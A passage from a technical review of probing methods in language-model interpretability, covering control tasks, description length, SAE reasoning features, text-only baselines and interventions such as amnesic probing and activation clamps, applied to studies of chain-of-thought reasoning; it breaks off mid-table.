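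To find the heights in such a problem, the probe only has to tell the rule from the facts. With only one fact and one rule in the prompt, it did this perfectly even on a randomly initialised LLaMA, which makes the normalised score zero divided by zero, though Hou and colleagues list it as 100. With longer prompts, the probe's scores differed between the trained model and the random one. ARC includes trees of depth two, but on those the ordering score was at its lowest and LLaMA got nearly half the questions wrong.

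The probe's scores on LLaMA also do not match the model's performance. On ARC, the probe could almost always select the relevant statements, although LLaMA often failed to answer. On ProofWriter with 24 statements, the fine-tuned LLaMA answered every question correctly, although the probe's score for selecting relevant statements was only 17. The evidence for GPT-2 is better. It supports the claim that, after fine-tuning, the model's attention favours the relevant numbers in the lower layers and the answer in the upper ones, and that its accuracy depends on heads that respond to the numbers' size. This is a narrower claim than that GPT-2 reasons step by step.

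### When a model works out its sub-answers

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested whether a model computes the answer before it starts writing its chain of thought. They used problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". After three worked examples, the model writes a chain that restates the equations, computes B=5, substitutes it to get A=1+5, and ends with A=6. The problems come in five levels, which differ in the number of steps, the order of the equations and whether one equation is irrelevant. Every value is a single digit.

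Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No expression such as 1+2 appeared in both sets, so the probes could not succeed by storing the result of each expression. They counted a value as available from the first position where a probe in at least one layer was more than 90% accurate.

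In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes on problems like the one above had only 17.9% accuracy for A and 50.5% for B before the chain began. During the chain, both reached 100%. Eight other models showed the same pattern. In five of the nine models, accuracy for A before the chain was exactly 17.8%, which is probably the rate for always guessing the most common digit. When the problem gave a value directly, as in B=2, probes recovered it with 100% accuracy before the chain.

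The low probe accuracy earlier on is more informative than the high accuracy during the chain. The probe for B passed 90% just before the model wrote "5", which is unsurprising because a state that is about to produce a 5 has to encode it. A failed probe is usually weak evidence that something is absent. Shalev Merin showed that a digit from a word problem was present at the last prompt token in four models, yet a probe given one prompt at a time decoded it with at most 52% accuracy, even after training on 45,000 questions. But such a probe decoded both numbers almost perfectly on bare additions, where the prompts differ only in their numbers. Kudo and colleagues' prompts are closer to these additions because all problems within a level share a format, so their failed probes are more informative than most.

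The 50.5% accuracy for B is harder to interpret. It is well above chance, so the activations already contain some information related to B. This could be a partly computed sum or traces of the two digits the model has yet to add.

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find out what the answers depend on. They ran the model on two problems of the same form and copied activations from one run into the other, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the chain could switch the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the problem statement had little effect. The 5 in "B=5" depended on the model's restatement of B=2+3 in the chain, and hardly at all on the same equation in the problem. The 5 in "A=1+5" depended on the written "B=5", so the model was probably reading the result it had already written instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

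Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute their answers while writing the chain of thought and that the chain faithfully reflects this computation. In a later retest by Shalev Merin, the results were consistent with their claim about timing when models answered without a chain of thought, but inconclusive when models wrote one.

The patching is evidence that the model does depend on the chain, which the probes alone could not have shown. But Kudo and colleagues kept the text of the chain fixed up to the token they were testing, so it still contained the original numbers whatever they patched into the problem statement. The experiment therefore shows which source the model follows when the problem's activations and the written chain disagree, but not whether the problem's activations helped to determine the chain, a question they leave out of scope.

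The result also depends on the format of the worked examples. When they went straight to the answer, Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8% of these problems, so it must have done the arithmetic without writing it down. The best probe for B before the answer reached 69.1% in this format, compared with 50.5% when the examples contained full chains. This suggests that the model does more of the computation later when the examples lead it to write out each step.

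### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check for probes that learn the task by themselves. Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other classes. Their random version, called a control task, gives each word the same random tag wherever it occurs. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

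A linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer scored almost the same on real tags, but their selectivity was very different:

$$97.2 - 71.2 = 26.0 \quad \text{(linear)}, \qquad 97.3 - 92.8 = 4.5 \quad \text{(MLP)}.$$

The MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise a random tag for most words could also have memorised their real tags. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 while barely reducing its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

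Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words, which gives the probe a shortcut. On an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, the probe reached 96.3%, close to its accuracy on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

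A random network shows how much of a probe's accuracy depends on the model's training, while a control task shows how much the probe can memorise. Hou and colleagues call their randomly initialised model a control task and cite Hewitt and Liang, but it tests the effect of training. Their probe had little chance to memorise answers anyway, because its inputs were attention weights and not the numbers themselves. In Kudo and colleagues' study, the unseen expressions in the test set serve much of the same purpose as a control task. The comparison between positions also helps, since probes of the same kind with equally many training examples failed before the chain and succeeded during it. Neither study's main result is likely to come from a probe that learned the task by itself.

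A control task has to randomise whatever the probe could exploit, which in reasoning studies is often something other than word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control.

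Control accuracy can reflect more than memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The proposed explanation is that the model's representations can themselves help with a random task, so a high control score may not be due entirely to the probe.

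### Description length

A control task compares two accuracies after training and ignores how hard each was to reach. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort as well. Imagine a sender who knows the labels $y$ and a receiver who has only the activations $x$. The sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels with a plain code, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total cost is

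$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid x_j)},$$

where $B$ is the number of blocks and $q_{b-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. A label to which the probe gives probability 0.5 costs one bit, and a label at 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. The code is short if a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern.

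Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with an MLP probe. On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). This makes sense because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the code length, the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, while ranking them by code length never did. Code length also separates trained from random networks more clearly. In a similar tagging experiment, accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo's first layer and 95.7% with a random version, but their code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

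### The information is already in the input

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to the question behind these controls, which is whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task. They argue that if a probe measures how much information a representation contains about a property, the two are the same, and the best probe is the most accurate one, however large. A pure lookup table is the best solution to a control task, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues consider memorising part of knowing a language.

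They then show that this definition leaves little for a probe to discover. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R$ the model's vectors for it, and $T$ the property. The mutual information $I(T;S)$ is the amount by which knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $T$, and processing can never increase it. If different sentences always produce different vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so

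$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;R) \;\ge\; I(T;S), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad I(T;R) = I(T;S).$$

The vectors contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. The same is true for reasoning problems. The equations "A=1+B, B=2+3" already determine that A is 6, so a sufficiently powerful probe could read them from the activations and solve them itself. Its success would not show that the model had solved them.

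A model can change how easily a simple probe extracts the information. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as another way to understand probing, but say that nobody has defined it well. In their own experiments, they compared Google's BERT model with simple word vectors that ignore context. They estimated that BERT carried more information about part-of-speech tags than the word vectors did in only five of 11 languages, and slightly less in the other six. In theory BERT can't carry less, so the estimates must partly reflect how hard the information was to extract with limited data.

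Kudo and colleagues' results are therefore meaningful only because their probes are weak. If a linear probe fails before the chain of thought and succeeds during it, the value has become linearly readable, and later layers could in principle use it. Description length is one way to measure this kind of change.

### What a perfect score leaves open

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still presents high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes a property. However, a linear probe can also read the sum $s = a+b$ of two digits that the model has copied but never added. It can give each candidate answer $k$ the score

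$$z_k = ks - \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s-k)^2,$$

which is highest at $k = a+b$. The probe is always right, even on pairs of digits that it never saw in training. For a control task, give each of the 100 possible pairs a random answer. A linear probe can't fit many of these from two copied digits, so its selectivity is high. The code for the real sums is short, because the probe needs only one direction. All the controls then give excellent results although the model has computed nothing. Mixing addition and subtraction, as Kudo and colleagues did, makes such a false success harder, because the same direction cannot give both $a+b$ and $a-b$.

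A probe that relies on wording can also pass a control that uses random labels. Random labels break the link between a word such as "took" and the operation, so the probe does worse on them and looks selective. None of the controls shows whether the model uses a value or which layer computed it.

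## Surface cues that explain a successful probe

Control tasks can't detect when a probe relies on wording, so researchers have to test the effect of wording directly. They can rephrase the text without changing the reasoning, or remove the reasoning while keeping the same words. They can also train a simple classifier on the text alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's. None of these tests directly edits the model's activations.

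In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish three kinds of reasoning in the model Qwen3-14B. They used one question set for each kind: LogiQA for deduction, ARC for induction and αNLI for abduction (inferring the most likely explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate. When the researchers removed whatever a regression could predict from a question's source, its number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probes had detected format.

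The fall to chance accuracy after removing the source doesn't show that the model fails to represent different kinds of reasoning. Each kind came from a single question set, so removing the source also removes the kind of reasoning, and accuracy would have fallen to chance either way. For the same reason, the 100% accuracy isn't evidence that the model does represent distinct kinds of reasoning. A better test needs texts in which the surface cue and the kind of reasoning vary independently.

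### SAE features chosen by contrast

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) built such texts for SAE features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* Many researchers look for reasoning features by running an SAE on texts with and without written-out reasoning, then picking the features that activate much more strongly on the texts with reasoning. A feature chosen this way is in effect a probe with a single input. It may respond to reasoning, or only to words such as "wait" that are common in chains of thought.

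Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

1. It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It does not activate on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. Its activation stays stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

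Selection by contrast tests only the first criterion. To carry it out, they took reasoning text from two collections, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, both with written-out reasoning. The other text came from the Pile, a large collection of general web text. They cut all samples to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each sample. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation:

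$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{\,R} - \bar a_i^{\,NR}}{s_i},$$

where $\bar a_i^{\,R}$ and $\bar a_i^{\,NR}$ are feature $i$'s average on reasoning and non-reasoning text, and $s_i$ is the pooled standard deviation. From each SAE, which usually had 16,384 features, they kept the 100 with the highest $d$.

In the main experiments, these features had an average $d$ between 0.68 and 1.04, conventionally a medium to large effect. Their activations on the two kinds of text still overlapped considerably. In one configuration, the top features activated more strongly on a random reasoning sample than on a random other sample only 67% of the time. The features chosen also depended on which reasoning text was used. A feature for reasoning in general should be chosen with both mathematics problems and general questions, but in Google's Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features chosen with one were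 also among the 100 chosen with the other.

### Inserting a few words

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting a common three-token phrase. They then computed Cohen's $d$ between the altered and unaltered texts and classified each feature by its largest effect: large (0.8 or more), medium (0.5 to 0.8), small (0.2 to 0.5) or negligible.

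Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning text or ranking method. They report that 45 to 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted tokens in the 14 main configurations, and 43 to 96% did across all 22. The table shows how many of the 100 candidates fell into each class in five of the configurations.

| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
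|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | Mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

The headline figure includes small effects, and nearly all the effects in Gemma 2 2B were small. Effects in the Gemma 3 models could be substantial. The 12B configuration in the table has the fewest responsive features of the 14 main configurations, yet insertion raised its average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 on real reasoning text. The median rose from 26.2 to only 68.5, compared with 144.2 on reasoning text, so strong responses in a minority of cases probably account for much of the higher average.

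This test shows that a few words can be enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature responds only to words. A feature that responded both to "wait" and to actual changes of plan would also fail the test. Ma and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out such mixed features.

### Paraphrases and counterexamples

Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to search for counterexamples for the features that did not respond to inserted tokens. The model received the texts that activated a feature most strongly and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote non-reasoning text with that pattern, and paraphrases of the original reasoning without it. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if the feature's activation on it exceeded half the maximum seen on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The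 search ran for up to ten rounds.

In the main experiments, Gemini classified none of the 248 features tested this way as genuine, and it was highly confident about 236 of them. One feature activated on reasoning about a girl who has seven stickers and gives four away, which included first-person planning such as "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers". It did not activate on a paraphrase that solves the same problem without the planning, but it did activate on a text about stocking a break room with coffee that uses "first", "next" and adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". This feature probably detects a style of writing.

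Other examples are less convincing. Some of the supposedly non-reasoning texts describe plans, such as the order in which to pack fragile china, and planning is arguably a kind of reasoning. Some paraphrases also lose content. One original multiplies 63 by 400 in two steps, while its paraphrase contains only a general remark that patterns and shortcuts make large multiplications easier. Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdicts, so its criteria for reasoning affected every stage. No feature passed in any configuration, so it is unclear whether a feature that did track reasoning would pass.

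Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B. While the model wrote its answers, they added the direction of one of the top three layer 22 features to the residual stream. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition went from 26.7% without steering to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features respectively. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Strengthening these features did not improve reasoning. Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract, but 13.6% is worse than guessing on a test with four options per question, which suggests that steering had damaged the model's answers more generally. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what the features represent, and Ma and colleagues don't consider steering a reliable test of that.

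### Why a sparsity penalty preserves "wait"

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect SAE features to respond to cues. Suppose that the activation on a reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue such as "wait" and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. They model $g$ as random, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of one. They also assume that the SAE has a feature for each of these $k$ directions, all at right angles, so that it could copy $h$ perfectly. The feature values $z$ are those that minimise

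$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the copying error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in $z$. Because the directions are at right angles, one can solve for each value separately. If $x_i$ is the component of $h$ along direction $i$, the solution is

$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\big(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big).$$

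Every component shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any component smaller than that disappears. The cue is a single component of size $a$, so most of it survives if $a$ is large. The varied content is divided among $k-1$ components with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, and if there are enough of them, almost all fall below the threshold. The theorem puts a limit on how much remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{k} z_i^2\Big] \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

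For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, with 100 directions for the varied content. The cue and the content are then equally strong in $h$. The cue's feature has a value of 0.75, but at most 1.4% of the content's squared length remains.

The argument holds only if reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a model had one direction for "this step revises an earlier one", whatever the wording, the penalty would preserve that direction as well as it preserves the one for "wait". The theorem also does not describe how training finds the features. Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments, and it does not show that SAEs must miss reasoning.

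### Features for longer passages

If SAEs favour cues partly because they have to reproduce every token's activation, training them on longer passages might reduce that tendency. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tests this idea on Qwen3.5-9B. Its Mean-Chunk SAE averages the residual stream over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and learns to reproduce the average. The paper compares it with two SAEs that encode one token at a time.

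For each of five relations, the researchers chose one feature from each sparse autoencoder (SAE). The relations were causal mechanism, planning, backtracking (revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information), conditional assumption and induction. A language model wrote 500 passages for each relation, of which 400 were used to choose the features and 100 were kept for testing. The model then wrote two new versions of each test passage, one that kept the relation but avoided the usual cue words, and one that kept cue words but removed the relation. A feature counted as detecting a relation if its activation exceeded a threshold set so that at most 5% of ordinary documents would pass it.

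Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words. The two token-level features each detected under 5%, about the false-alarm rate allowed on ordinary text. The results across all five relations are more modest. Wang, Yang and colleagues averaged the share of cue-free passages that a feature detected and the share of cue-only passages on which it did not activate, so a feature that never activated would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three versions of another chunk-level SAE, trained both to reproduce a chunk and to predict its neighbour, scored 59 to 64%.

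These results are evidence against the view that sparsity alone limits SAE features to surface cues, since the chunk-level and token-level SAEs had the same sparsity limit. But if anything, they support what Ma and colleagues found about token-level SAEs, because the token-level backtracking features were nearly useless without their cues.

The comparison also favours the chunk-level SAEs, because the cue-free passages left out the words that had activated the token-level features but not those that had activated Mean-Chunk's. The language model wrote the new passages without information about how the features responded to them, whereas Ma and colleagues searched for texts that would trigger the wrong response in each particular feature. The test also measures only whether a feature responds to backtracking in a passage that another model wrote. Qwen could represent backtracking while reading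 the passage without using the same feature when it revises its own plan. Averaging over a whole chunk also hides which token position holds a value, which someone tracing a circuit needs to know.

### Baselines that read only the text

A simpler check is to train a second classifier on the text alone, with the same labels as the probe. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that the model has computed anything. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) made this comparison in *Human Interventions as Labels* for language-model agents that ask unnecessary questions. Each agent saw a list of three items and a short request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and could either act or ask a clarifying question. Four of the five models asked a question in 84 to 90% of cases where only one item fitted the request.

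A linear probe at the last token of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the agent would ask. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was between 0.997 and 1.0 in all five models. But in Qwen2.5-3B, a baseline that used only the prompt's words and simple facts about the listed items reached 0.93 to 0.99. The models always chose the highest-scoring next token, so the prompt determined what they would do, and the baseline could learn much of the relationship between the two. The probe was also well above chance at the first layer, before the model could have done much processing. Zavattari and colleagues call their reading of the probe results "deflationary" and base their claims on an intervention instead.

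The gap between probe and baseline depends on what the probe predicts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes outperformed the prompt's features by at most about three percentage points at predicting whether a model's answer was correct, a difference within the noise. The gap was 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse a question or make up an answer. Probes scored 98.2% at predicting whether a question fell before or after a cutoff date, but text features alone scored about 95% because the question usually mentioned the year.

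Some probes beat text baselines by a wide margin. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict three properties of the capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries written with misleading surface cues, the probes got all three properties right 60% of the time, compared with 36 to 39% for three text baselines. This is stronger evidence than beating the baselines on ordinary queries, because a probe that relied on the usual cues should have failed along with the baselines. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) also reports that probes in three models identified the type of reasoning step better than classifiers that used only the step's words or only its position.

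Beating a word-count baseline rules out a simple explanation of a probe's success in terms of vocabulary, but it does not show that the model carries out the reasoning step. A language model's activations represent the meaning of a text in far more detail than word counts do, so a probe can beat the baseline by recognising what a passage describes.

### Trace length and the point where reasoning fails

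A baseline can be even simpler than a word count. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tried to find the step at which a chain of thought goes irreversibly wrong. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. They stopped each failed chain at many points and let the model continue from there several times. Let $V_t$ be the chance of reaching the right answer from step $t$. The failing step is the first one after which this chance never again exceeds 10%:

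$$t_{\text{fail}} = \min\Big\{t : \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'} \le 0.1\Big\}.$$

For the smaller model, they trained a probe on the activations of completed chains to point to this step. Their baseline, the length rule, always guesses the same fraction of the way through:

$$\hat t = \mathrm{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big),$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and $f$ is a single number fitted on other problems. On 2,289 failed chains from problems outside the training set, the probe came within two steps of the failing step 46.3% of the time, and the length rule 46.9%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. On the larger model, a probe of a different design reached 40 to 43% against 50% for the rule. The rule works because failures tend to come late, typically 70 to 75% of the way through.

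The activations may still contain information about where the reasoning failed. The probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the chains, and on those chains each was right about equally often, so the probe was not merely estimating length. An average of several probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setup, but not under another. The labels are also noisy, because the researchers estimated each chance of success from only 4 to 16 continuations. In about half the chains, the activation they stored for the final step came from an earlier step.

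Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a chain's final answer was correct. It reached an AUC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or changed course, reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The probe's lead was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for crediting the activations. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features improved the prediction, so the activations contain some information about correctness that those features don't capture.

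## Tests of whether the model uses what a probe reads

Even a probe that outperforms every text baseline may read information that has no effect on the model's output. Networks easily learn to encode such information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent networks to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose between the three answers.

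They then trained a probe on the network's activations to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half of the accuracy above chance came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, but the probe still read tense about equally well whether or not tense could help with the task.

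Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to test whether a probe can read information that the task doesn't require. The networks read two strings of the letters a and b and predicted whether the first implied the second, which was defined as both beginning with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still tell, well above chance, whether a string contained a c. It did worse on networks with fewer dimensions, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information.

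### Removing the information

A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. Their removal step works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations. Its weight matrix $W$ picks out the directions that it reads.
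2. Delete those directions from every activation, replacing $x$ with $x - BB^{\top}x$, where the columns of $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $W$.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and delete its directions too. Stop when a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.

The removal has to be complete. If some of the information survives, the model can still use it, and a small loss in performance would wrongly suggest that the property does not matter. The removal also has to be selective, meaning that it leaves other information intact (Hewitt and Liang use the word differently). Otherwise the model may get worse because it lost something else.

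To check selectivity, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the correct labels back to the model as extra input and retrained the final step that predicts the word. If accuracy recovers, losing the property itself can explain the drop. The table gives percentages for the last layer. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
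|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing the information about them did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy much more than removing random directions did, and giving the model the part-of-speech labels back restored accuracy to more than 92%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt the model's performance.

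The large drop for grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. Returning the labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%.

In all these tests, BERT could see the word it had to output. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was about 57% with nothing deleted. Deleting grammatical relations and deleting random directions both reduced it to 4.7%, so that test gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to infer the word.

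It is harder to guarantee that the removal is complete, because the procedure deletes only what a linear classifier can find. When the researchers removed information about the 12 parts of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word unmasked, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Those layers had rebuilt most of the missing information. So if removing a property at an early layer doesn't hurt the model's performance, that is not good evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

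Removing a property at different layers also shows whether the model relies on it at the same layers where a probe can read it. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers.

### Minimal pairs

Intermediate values in reasoning raise a further difficulty because the inputs they depend on also leave traces. Shalev Merin developed a set of tests for this problem, starting with digits that the model only has to copy. The method makes ten versions of a word problem that differ only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten activations at the last prompt token must then come from that digit. Subtracting their average removes what the versions share, such as the topic and wording, and a probe learns to read the digit from the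 remainder.

On kinds of question it was not trained on, this minimal-pair probe averaged between 79 and 88% accuracy in three models and reached 92 to 97% in a fourth. An ordinary probe, which takes one prompt at a time, reached 12 to 27% on the same prompts, where chance is 10%. It failed to detect the digit because the variation between questions was much larger than the variation due to the digit. For prompts this varied, the result weakens Ravichander and colleagues' suggestion that a failed probe can be more meaningful than a successful one.

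The minimal-pair probe needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that information is present but cannot decode it from a single new prompt. It also does not distinguish a value the model copied from one it computed.

### Copied, mixed or computed

Shalev Merin applies three further tests of whether the model uses what a probe reads. Suppose a problem contains the numbers $m$ and $n$, and the question is whether the model has computed $m+n$. The prompts now vary both numbers and keep everything else fixed.

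If the model has only copied the numbers $m$ and $n$, the part of the activation that varies has the form $f(m) + g(n)$, so a linear probe gives each possible answer a score that is a function of $m$ plus a function of $n$. The same kind of probe can produce any such score from a list of zeros and ones that marks which two numbers appeared. Its accuracy on this list is the copy ceiling. Only accuracy above the ceiling is evidence that the model has combined the numbers, because a linear probe can add two copied digits by itself. The target is usually the remainder of $m+n$ after division by 5 rather than the last digit of the sum. The sum and difference of two numbers are always both odd or both even, so a probe for the last digit could gain accuracy from a trace of the difference.

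A network can also combine two numbers without adding them. Many nonlinear mixtures of $m$ and $n$ make the sum and the difference partly readable at the same time. The operation swap therefore uses problems in matching versions, one in which a friend gives Maya more stickers and one in which the friend takes some. After a regression has removed the copies, let $S$ and $D$ be the shares of the remaining variance that the sum and the difference explain, with a subscript for problems that add or subtract. The test computes

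$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{+} - D_{+}) + (D_{-} - S_{-})\big], \qquad N = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(S_{+} + D_{-}).$$

The activations follow the operation if both terms in round brackets are positive, $I$ is reliably above zero, and $I/N$ is at least 0.30. Shalev Merin set the 0.30 threshold using 420 simulated datasets that contained mixtures but no computed value; $I/N$ never exceeded 0.19 in these datasets. An earlier version of the test compared probe accuracies and missed a value that the model was about to write. At that position, a probe could read even random functions of the two digits with 99 to 100% accuracy, which left no room for its accuracy to differ between their sum and their difference.

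The last test is a clamp, which swaps only the candidate value's directions between two problems:

$$x \leftarrow x + QQ^{\top}(x' - x).$$

Here $x'$ is the activation from a partner problem with a different value. The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions that distinguish the candidate's possible values, after the directions that encode the copied inputs are removed. If those directions are left in, the clamp can change the output just by changing a copied digit. In one experiment, the model wrote the partner's value in 30% of pairs when the clamp included the copied-input directions and in 2% when it did not.

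A value counts as used if the clamp produces the predicted output at least ten percentage points more often than a swap of random directions does, and as unused if that advantage is reliably below two points. Results in between are classed as unclear.

### A readable country with no effect on the answer

The clearest result comes from two-hop prompts about countries, which give Qwen2.5-7B a city's name and require it to output the capital of that city's country. For each of 1,038 cities the model had learned about, Shalev Merin swapped the model's activations with those for a city in another country.

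| Position | Country readable | Answer changes after whole swap | After clamping the country's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city's name | Yes | 85% | 79% |
| Last token of the prompt | 92–100% from layer 12 on | 0% | 0% |

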